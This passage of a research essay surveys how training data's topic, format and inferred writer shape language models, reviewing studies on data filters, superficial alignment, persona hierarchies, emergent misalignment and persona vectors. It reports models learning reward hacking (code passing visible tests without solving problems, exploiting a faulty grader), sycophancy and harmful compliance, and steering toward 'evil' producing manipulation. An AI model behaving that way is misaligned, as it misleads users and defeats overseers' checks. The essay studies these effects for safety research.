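In the mixture for both tests, for example, tutorials make up 20.3 percent of the text and science and technology makes up 25.5 percent, so tutorials on science and technology should make up about 5.2 percent. Where the collection had too few pages of some combination, Wettig and colleagues used all of them and took more pages from the other combinations.

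They then trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and tested them on nine benchmarks. The average score was 51.6 percent with the collection's natural proportions, 53.7 percent with the topics adjusted, and 53.4 percent with the formats adjusted. Adjusting both raised it to 54.6 percent, so format contributes something that topic does not.

This is good evidence that topic and format matter, but weaker evidence for the view's other claim, that nothing else does. Quality filters offer a way to examine that second claim.

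### What quality filters select

A quality filter is a small model that scores every page so that developers can keep the best ones. Wettig and colleagues examined two filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext scores a page by its resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Neither filter uses format labels, but both considerably change the balance of formats. The table gives each format's percentage share of the text, including its share in the mixture that Wettig and colleagues chose for the two tests.

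| Format | Whole collection | Mixture for both tests | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
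| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries, and nearly eliminates user reviews. DCLM-fasttext triples the share of question-and-answer forums and keeps far more fiction and comments than FineWeb-Edu does.

The table also complicates the finding that forum text lowers scores. The mixture for both tests more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums but cuts comment sections, a format that here includes ordinary discussion forums. CORE's interactive discussion register combines posts by strangers who diagnose a broken login with posts by regulars who joke about it, so the average score of a model trained on that register may hide the benefit of one kind of text. The two studies also seem to disagree about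 opinion. Reviews belong to the register that helped in Myntti and colleagues' study, but they disappear from this mixture. Opinion blogs or advice may explain that register's benefit, or the difference may come from the choice of target tests.

If a filter helps only by changing the balance of topics and formats, random pages in the same proportions should help just as much. Wettig and colleagues tested this. For FineWeb-Edu, the random pages recovered 84 percent of the average gain, which strongly supports the view that topic and format explain the effects of source. For DCLM-fasttext, they recovered only 35 percent, so most of the benefit came from choosing particular pages within each topic and format.

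Wettig and colleagues suggest that the remainder may reflect features such as misspellings and factual errors. Researchers would normally treat these as quality problems, but a reader would also take them as evidence about the writer, since a careful expert makes fewer of both. The DCLM filter gives higher scores to pages that sound like answers from an AI assistant. So "quality" may include some of the speaker variables that this view leaves out. Such filters also raise the question of whose writing they remove.

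### Post-training as a choice of format

The same assumption appears in an influential account of post-training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to behave as developers and users want) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

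"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning Meta's LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without any reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the model's responses to 300 new prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent. The fine-tuned model could also hold a conversation, although none of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue.

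This resembles the persona selection model, except that post-training chooses a format instead of a character.

The difference is harder to see because of how Zhou and colleagues picked their examples. They automatically collected answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, because these suited a helpful assistant. They chose Reddit posts by hand, because the most popular answers there tend to be jokes or trolling. They discarded Stack Exchange answers that used "I" or "my", and wrote 200 more answers themselves in a uniform tone. They were selecting a voice. Since a joke and a serious answer can have the same layout, "format" in their hypothesis has to cover tone and attitude as well as layout to describe what they did.

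They did not train one model on helpful answers and another on trolling answers with the same layout, so their results don't show whether the model learned the layout or the helpful voice. In a smaller test, they trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale. But the filters selected for length and popularity as well as voice, so any of these could explain the difference.

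Later researchers have mostly tried to make the hypothesis more precise. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early experiments showed only that superficial methods work up to a point, and did not measure how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the central terms, including "knowledge" and "subdistribution of formats", too vague to test. It also points out that supporters have offered three seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence: that it is enough to give a few examples, to change a few of a network's parameters, or to write a good prompt. It proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

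A precise definition of that kind could show how much new information post-training adds, but not whether that information specifies a format or a person, because "write like a patient expert" can be as short an instruction as "write in numbered steps". The claim that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's abilities also looks weaker than it did in 2023, because small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

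### What accuracy scores leave out

In a newer register study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers continued pretraining nine models on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal Québec French. Scores on grammar tests barely changed. Understanding of Québec expressions was on average 5.3 points higher after formal text than after informal text. Informal text lowered it in eight of the nine models but improved all nine models' understanding of standard French expressions.

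This result is some evidence against a simple version of the speaker view. If casual posts had made the models better at imitating a Québec speaker, they should also have understood local expressions better. But the test measured understanding, and a model might start to use an expression in the right places without getting better at explaining what it means.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to measuring voice. It compares the linguistic features of model and human writing within each register, and finds that the ranking of models changes from one to another. The comparison could not determine whether each model's habits came from its training data or from other choices, such as how its developers aligned it. A model could also match the grammar of forum posts perfectly without sharing any of their writers' opinions.

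None of these studies measures traits, beliefs or stance (the writer's attitude toward the subject). Their results neither require a speaker variable nor rule one out. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to change the writer while holding topic, format and quality fixed.

Let *x* be a passage, and let *y* be a continuation about something the passage never mentions, such as what its writer would do with a lost wallet. If only topic *T*, format *F* and quality *Q* matter, then

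> p(y | x) = p(y | T(x), F(x), Q(x))

Two passages with the same three labels should therefore make the same behavior equally likely, regardless of who wrote them. If a model's predictions still vary with the source community when the labels match, the labels omit information that the model uses.

Researchers could test this view by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on answers about SQL injection, one on answers from CTF players and the other on answers from security staff at banks. The two sets would match in layout, length, correctness and spelling. The researchers would then measure attitudes that appear in neither set, such as how likely a narrator is to return a lost wallet or to test a stranger's website without permission.

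If only topic, format and quality matter, the two copies should respond alike. If models infer writers, the copies should differ in the same direction as CTF players and bank staff do when asked the same questions. The direction matters because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers somewhat. The questions should also come in several formats, since fine-tuning experiments have found that a reply's format can affect how often misaligned behaviour appears.

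The labels have to be fixed before the experiment starts. Otherwise, a defender of the format view could answer any positive result by inventing narrower formats, such as "answers by CTF players", until the format label identified the writer. Some existing labels already include information about the writer. WebOrganizer's definition of a news article requires that journalists wrote it, and its definition of a personal blog requires that an individual wrote it, typically about personal experiences and opinions. Roussinov and colleagues include the author's purpose in their definition of genre. When a study finds that format affects a model, part of that effect may therefore come from information about the writer.

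## The view that fine-tuning changes a default shared by every context

According to a third view, a chat model uses some of the same mechanisms in every conversation. Fine-tuning changes those mechanisms, so a behaviour learned in one context also appears in unrelated ones. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer a writer or recognise a kind of page.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what looks like a case of fine-tuning changing a shared default. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor. One of the rewards used to train it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as these mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI also found creature words in the examples it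 used for later fine-tuning, so training on reused text may have caused some of the increase. Experiments with fixed training data avoid that complication.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a chat model has a default persona, which appears when there is no system prompt, and local personas, which particular system prompts bring out. The default also influences behaviour under every local persona. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default itself, and the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. When the persona is distant from the default, fine-tuning mostly changes the local persona, and the behaviour stays with that prompt.

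They started by testing Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. They trained it to accept harmful requests, using examples with no system prompt, and its acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. When they then added a system prompt that told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26 percent.

The main experiment depends on two measurements. The first is narrowness, which compares a behaviour's frequency under the training prompt with its frequency elsewhere:

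> Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over other prompts s′

Here *B(s′; s)* is how often a model trained under prompt *s* shows the behaviour under prompt *s′*. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0 percent of answers with that prompt and 39.4 percent with others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. With three other training prompts, the rates averaged 63.8 percent under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under others, so the behaviour hardly spread beyond the prompt used in training.

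The second measurement, persona distance, compares the model's activations with and without a system prompt. Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 web passages after each system prompt, and again with no system prompt, and averaged the activations at the last input token in each case. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is zero when they point the same way.

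The researchers trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base chat models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about mathematics, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Greater distance was associated with greater narrowness, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Distance therefore predicts a good deal about which prompts will keep a behaviour contained, but leaves much unexplained.

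It is less clear that the distance measures a persona, because the average includes everything a system prompt changes in the network. Some of the prompts describe a character, such as an angel or a merchant, but one is an instruction to keep reasoning short and another is a string of random words and symbols. The distance may partly measure how unusual a prompt is.

### Where the behaviour sits, and how to move it

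Zhao and colleagues looked for the shared part by activation patching. One layer at a time, they replaced a fine-tuned model's activations with those the original model computed for the same input. If this makes the behaviour rarer, the replaced activations were helping to cause it. They did this at the system prompt, and separately at the short marker, identical in every chat, that opens the assistant's turn.

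Patching the system prompt had more effect on habits that stayed with their training prompt, while patching the marker had more effect on habits that spread beyond it. In a model trained to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the marker at one middle layer lowered hacking from 72 to 46 percent. These results fit a division between shared and local parts, but the division can't be clean, because the network has already processed the system prompt when it reaches the marker and the activations there also carry information about the context.

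Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then with one. Under the remaining prompts, 46.4 percent of answers mentioned goblins after the first stage and 68.0 percent after the second. The second stage alone produced only 0.4 percent, so the earlier training made its effect spread much more to other prompts.

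In another experiment, they deliberately moved a prompt towards the default. They first trained a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to reproduce the responses it would have given to ordinary web text with no system prompt. Then they taught it the target behaviours under the mentor prompt. The table gives the resulting narrowness in percentage points, with controls that used other prompts as the target.

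| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| An "echo" persona matched to an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default entirely removed the narrowness of reward hacking. Goblins changed much less and stayed mostly with the mentor, even though the distance had fallen by more than 90 percent. The last row also fits the theory poorly, because training on two unrelated personas barely moved the mentor but still made sycophancy spread further.

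If a shared default carries behaviour between contexts, holding the default still should stop the spread. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a penalty they call persona-preserving regularization. During fine-tuning under prompt *s*, the training objective becomes

> loss = task loss under s + KL(original model ‖ new model), with no system prompt

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, so the second term penalises any change in what the model writes when it has no system prompt. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B showed the goblin behaviour slightly more often than before under the helpful-assistant prompt, at 61.0 percent, but its rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent. Although the penalty applied in only one context, it reduced the behaviour in more than a dozen others. This is the paper's best evidence that the contexts share something.

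A version of the penalty for reinforcement learning had a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that let the model supply its own test function. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42 to 55 percent of answers, depending on the test prompt, including 54 percent under a prompt that forbade it. The penalty cut this to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A standard KL penalty, which compares the models under the training prompt itself, also eliminated the hacking but lost most of that gain.

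This is useful to developers but less informative about the theory. Hacking disappeared under the training prompt too, so the penalty did not confine a learned behaviour to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from trying the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

### A straight line from one topic to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied the topic between training and testing, rather than the prompt. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on that topic and on others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repair. They did the same for sycophancy and repeated the training with many learning rates and other settings.

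For each pair of topics, the two rates fell close to a single line:

> Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Suppose, for illustration, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.7. Models that give unsafe medical advice 10, 50 and 90 percent of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 8, 31 and 65 percent of the time.

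All 14 fits in the main comparison had an R² of at least 0.9, so the line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation across models and settings. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder. The median R² fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice, and in seven of 50 tests the line did worse than guessing the new model's own average. For sycophancy, the median was 0.94. The typical error was about 10 percentage points in both cases.

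Developers can make a model give unsafe advice on new topics less often by lowering the learning rate or shortening training, but this works mostly because the model learns less on the training topic.

A shared default would explain the line neatly. Let *t* be the strength of a trait that fine-tuning sets once for all topics. Suppose an answer about topic *d* is unsafe when *k_d t* plus some normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold *c_d*. Then

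> p_d = Φ(k_d t − c_d), so Φ⁻¹(p_d) = k_d t − c_d

Writing this for two topics and eliminating *t* gives a straight line with slope k_new/k_trained. Changing the learning rate changes *t*, which moves the model along the line. The derivation does not determine what *t* represents. It could be a setting inside the network or the degree to which the Assistant resembles a reckless adviser.

The choice of layers did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers of each model, the slope from medicine to home repair was 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. The last three gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of unsafe-advice topics. The difference appears mainly once a model has learned the behaviour well. Among pairs of runs with similar rates of unsafe answers on the training topic, both above 50 percent, training the last layers instead of the first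 lowered the rate on new topics by a median of 28 percentage points.

In a steering experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, adding an "unsafe" direction worked best in the middle layers, and its slope did not decline steadily with depth. This complicates the possibility that early layers hold the shared part and late layers the local part. The paper does not explain the effect of depth.

Sycophancy was an exception. Models became about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic, whether training changed early or late layers. Agreement with the user may depend so little on subject matter that changing the topic did not meaningfully change the context.

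The study's definition of unsafe is also broad. The main judge labelled 25.4 percent of a large sample of answers unsafe, but only 4.3 percent of the same answers counted as unsafe under the stricter rubric from the original emergent misalignment experiments. The straight lines appeared with both measures, but much of what spread was bad advice about another subject rather than open malice.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

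These results show how far a behaviour spreads, but they don't explain why training on narrow examples produces a general change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by building a model with only the narrow change and comparing it with one that had the general change.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made their model give bad medical answers about 60 percent of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40 percent of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the bad answers to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well. They confined the bad answers by adding a KL penalty on other subjects, much like the one Zhao and colleagues later used on other prompts. The model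 then gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The narrow solution fitted even the medical examples less well than the general one, needed a larger change to the network, and deteriorated faster when the researchers added noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again.

In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers proposed a reason, which a reader then developed. The rule "give bad advice if the question is medical" requires a model to classify each question as medical or not, while the rule "give bad advice" doesn't. Some questions are hard to classify. A pain in the jaw, for example, might count as dental. Any uncertainty lowers the probability that the model gives to the bad answer, and training penalises that heavily. Another reader doubted that a model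 which recognises medical questions so easily would be uncertain often enough for this to matter, and nobody had tested the idea directly.

Even if it is right, it assumes that bad medical advice and praise for dictators belong to one rule in the first place. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, a 2026 paper by Minegishi and colleagues, offers an explanation in terms of the directions that represent features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Suppose fine-tuning pushes activations a distance δ along feature *u*. Their component along another feature *v* then changes by

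> δ × cos(angle between u and v)

If the cosine is 0.3, a push of 10 units towards careless medical advice also moves the activations 3 units towards whatever *v* represents. This doesn't require the model to infer who is speaking. But the geometry came from pretraining, and two harmful features may plausibly lie close together because the same characters display both. A reader of Soligo and colleagues' post similarly suggested that being a stereotypical villain predicts a great deal of text. An inferred speaker may therefore explain why the general solution is easy.

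### How far this departs from selecting a speaker

The default may also be a speaker that post-training selected. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) links the default persona to a direction in the model's activations that appears to encode the character types the Assistant draws on. Prompts can push a model away from the Assistant end of this direction, and some ordinary conversations make it drift. Zhao and colleagues themselves accept the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. The two theories could describe successive stages. Post-training would select a speaker, and later fine-tuning would mostly rewrite that speaker, as the gradient in the mixture formula suggests.

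However, Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" to mean a single pattern of behaviour, such as unsafe advice, while Zhao and colleagues in practice use it to mean an average of activations. Both studies teach a model a behaviour and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. The speaker view's most distinctive claim is about whether other traits change too, such as whether a model that learns to talk about goblins also expresses more enthusiasm for board games.

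A strict version of speaker selection would also predict a different relationship between topics. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weight *w* of a reckless adviser relative to a careful one, and *w* is the same for every topic. Each topic's rate of unsafe answers is then a weighted average of the two advisers' fixed rates on that topic, so plotting one topic against another gives a straight line in ordinary percentages, not in probits. If the reckless adviser always shows the behaviour and the careful one never does, both topics have the same rate, which is roughly what happened with sycophancy. The two kinds of line differ most near 0 and 100 percent, so a close probit fit over the whole range does not show which one is correct.

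Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, present evidence against simple versions of two views: that fine-tuning changes a fully shared default, and that it switches the model wholesale to an evil character. They measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. (Zhao and colleagues instead measured the distance from the training prompt to the default.) The farther away a test prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Under either view, the harm should not fade with distance like this.

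Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. On a larger set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. However, the instructed models varied a lot. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B but −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B, almost the same as Olmo's value after fine-tuning. A cartoonishly evil persona is also a poor stand-in for the character that someone would infer from insecure code.

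Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single default. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on bad medical advice, and removing it lowered that model's misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing a direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the medical model's misalignment to 15.3 percent, so the two kinds of training did not change the same direction. Surface features can also be mistaken for deep changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length explained most of the improvement when a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model at once.

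None of these experiments varies the source community. Zhao and colleagues vary system prompts, Mukherjee and colleagues vary topics, and language models wrote much of the training text. A system prompt states its context, whereas readers have to infer the context of a forum post. Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether persona distance predicts anything when the context comes from a document or a conversation.

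The two views do predict different results for behaviour learned far from the default. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model under a prompt that presents it as a CTF player writing up a solved task, and teach it an arbitrary habit, such as ending with a proverb. They then test it under two new prompts that are equally far from the default. One puts the same player, recognisable only by manner and interests, in a forum thread about a lost wallet, and the other puts a retired accountant in the same thread. If habits spread between contexts only through a shared default, proverbs should be equally common in both. If the model has associated the habit with a particular writer, it should use more proverbs when writing as the player.

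## Whether the model represents the writer before it answers

The speaker view and the format view predict different things about a model's activations. If models infer a writer, then after a model reads a forum post, and before it generates any text, its activations should contain information about the person who wrote the post. If only topic and format matter, the activations should contain information only about subject, layout and wording.

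### Truthful and untruthful speakers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test, on models that are now old. They started from the question of why other researchers had been able to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, when pretraining doesn't mark claims as true or false. The web contains both the claim that COVID vaccines are safe and the claim that contaminants in them cause cancer, and a model could repeat whichever is more common without any notion of truth.

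Their explanation is that reliable sources resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times both write formally and agree on many facts, so a model could learn to treat them as one kind of speaker. Joshi and colleagues call what such a group shares a persona, and their hypothesis has two parts:

1. A model infers from the context whether it is dealing with a truthful or an untruthful kind of speaker, represents this in its activations, and writes accordingly.
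2. It can do this only if the truthful sources in its training data have features in common.

To test the first part, they gave Alpaca, an early chat model, questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that invites popular misconceptions. They recorded the model's activations as it read each question, let it answer, and used another model to judge whether the answer was true. They then trained probes to predict that verdict from the question's activations alone. The best layer gave an F1 score of about 65 percent. The probe did no better than guessing when it used activations from the instruction that opened every prompt, and it improved as the model read more of the question. Probing the finished answer worked only slightly better.

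Joshi and colleagues tested the probe separately on the six largest categories of question, and it beat guessing in five of them. Differences in how much Alpaca knows about each topic therefore can't fully explain the result, but something else about the question could. For example, a question about which blood type makes people generous contains a false assumption, and a model could detect that without representing anyone who believes it. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably detects the question's style or its false assumptions.

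They next fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The facts in the two sets were unrelated. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help in judging whether one day's weather reflects the climate. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

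| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | BIG-bench, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training Alpaca on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering collections, did not make it more truthful, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement. Training on true answers also helped with categories that the researchers had left out of the training data, and a quarter of the training examples worked as well as all of them.

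However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score well there by learning to contradict the question. On BIG-bench, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by more than 23. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does. A shared default would explain both effects, since fine-tuning might change how truthfully the Assistant answers everything, but it would not explain why the probe's prediction changes with the question.

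### A world of unreliable arithmetic

The second part of the hypothesis concerns pretraining data, so Joshi and colleagues created their own and trained small networks on it. The data consisted of equations, each labelled with the agent who wrote it. Every operator had a right meaning and a wrong one. For example, if the right meaning was addition and the wrong one subtraction, an agent would give the result for 3 and 2 as either 5 or 1.

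In one version of this world, some agents nearly always used the right meaning, whatever the operator, and others nearly always used the wrong one. In the other version, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, and different agents were mostly right about different operators. In both versions, at least one agent was right about each operator, but only the first version had a recognisable group of truthful agents.

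The researchers then added new agents to each world, showed the network their work on three operators, and tested it on a fourth. In the first world, the network predicted that agents who had been right on the first three would also be right on the fourth, and likewise for agents who had been wrong. Its predictions in the second world did not follow this pattern. It even predicted that the most truthful new agent would make mistakes, apparently because the most similar known agent was wrong about the fourth operator. The network generalized truthfulness to new cases only when the agents in the training data had a shared structure.

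Just before the network in the first world answered, a probe could recover the right result in at least 92 percent of cases and the wrong result in at least 79 percent, whichever kind of agent was writing. The probe could recover the results of unrelated operations less than half the time. The network seems to have worked out both answers and then chosen between them based on the kind of agent. If large models do the same, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing how they choose, without teaching them any facts.

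But every equation included the agent's name, so the network never had to infer who was writing. The experiment is therefore closer to a web page with its address attached than to an unsigned post. Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia did leave out its authors' names, and the network learned to tell the authors apart, but that was also a toy world.

### A map of characters

*The Assistant Axis* covers much larger models and hundreds of characters. Lu and colleagues made a list of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They had a chat model answer 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role, and discarded responses that were out of character. Averaging the activations over the remaining responses gave a vector for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour as the Assistant, and defined the axis as

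> Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average of the role vectors

They also calculated the direction along which the roles differed most, leaving the Assistant out of the calculation. It was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models they tested: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. So the largest difference between characters in these models' representations is roughly how much each resembles the Assistant. Evaluators, reviewers, consultants and analysts are near the Assistant's end, while bards, ghosts, hermits and tricksters are near the other.

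A less important direction in Qwen groups hackers with spies, saboteurs and smugglers, opposite caregivers and counsellors. If Qwen places someone who writes a CTF writeup among hackers in general, it may associate that person with people who break in without permission.

The axis seems to exist before chat training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's responses through the base version of Gemma, they found nearly the same directions. They then steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model, in which the Assistant draws on people from the pretraining data.

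This is weaker evidence that a model infers who wrote an unfamiliar text, because the chat models were playing roles named in their prompts. A role also affects what a character talks about, so a pirate's answers will mention ships. The directions that distinguish characters account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

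### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each is a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy. In a textbook, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to find one. Given a description of the trait, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

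> v = average with the trait − average without it

To steer the model, researchers multiply the vector by a number α that sets the strength. With a vector for "evil", an α of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme and harmful text with apparent enthusiasm. A negative α suppresses the trait.

The model's activation along a persona vector at the last token of a prompt also predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. Joshi and colleagues probed the same point, after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates the reply.

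The vectors also help predict the effects of training. Researchers measure how far a training example's activations differ from the base model's along a trait's direction. Examples with a large difference are likely to strengthen that trait in the model, and they include some that ordinary content filters miss. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can also prevent the change, because the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the examples. Fine-tuning evidently moves models along directions that researchers can identify beforehand, as expected under both the speaker view and the shared-default view.

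But a writer has many traits, and Lambert also reports work by Feng and colleagues that suggests a model can adjust them separately. They extracted vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five, the personality dimensions that psychologists most often use. Vectors for different dimensions were nearly independent, and adding them combined their effects. The speaker view also requires that evidence of one trait lead the model to expect others that tend to accompany it in real people, which extracting a vector for one trait at a time doesn't test.

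### What people's own writing reveals

Unsigned writing contains information about its author. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) showed that small language models, each trained on one author's works, could distinguish eight authors perfectly. Models trained only on content words, or only on function words such as "the" and "of", did less well, and those trained only on sequences of parts of speech struggled. Much of an author's style therefore lies in word choice, which makes style hard to separate from topic.

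In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) came closest to asking a forum writer about a lost wallet. They represented each person by 128 numbers, chosen so that a chat model with fixed weights, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, would predict that person's posts well. They then asked the model about other situations, such as what it would do in the first ten minutes at a party where it knew only one person. A classifier trained on real people's posts predicted the person's Myers-Briggs type from the answers.

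They scored these guesses by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a trait gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The interview answers scored 0.782 with the right person's numbers, 0.468 with someone else's and 0.556 with none. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could also use the numbers after the researchers trained a small adapter for it, but it scored only 0.592.

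A model can carry something from a person's posts into answers about unrelated situations. This might be personality, but Cho and Cheong warn that the classifier may partly respond to topic or vocabulary. Every method they tried gave weak results on the Big Five, which has better scientific support than Myers-Briggs. The largest differences between people's numbers did not correspond to personality type.

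The optimisation also did much of the inferring for the model, so a simpler comparison in the same study is more relevant to ordinary reading. When the researchers just put five of a person's posts in the prompt, the interview score was 0.656, a tenth above the score with no information about the person. Across three ways of scoring and two sets of questions, the posts raised the score by between 0.06 and 0.18. This suggests that a small model picks up some of a writer's traits from a few posts by itself, though it may also have copied their vocabulary. Imitating a person's manner is harder still. According to the full title of *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models "still struggle to imitate the implicit writing styles of everyday authors".

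### Neurons for a source, and a missing control

A model that represents individual writers only weakly might still represent their community or website. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons that respond to the source of a document in the Pile, a training dataset that combines several labelled sources. One neuron activated almost only on documents from the US patent office. Others responded to French or to the programming language Go.

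The researchers also switched such neurons off. This made predictions worse in the matching context and hardly changed them elsewhere, so the models were using these neurons. The effect depended on model size. Removing one neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

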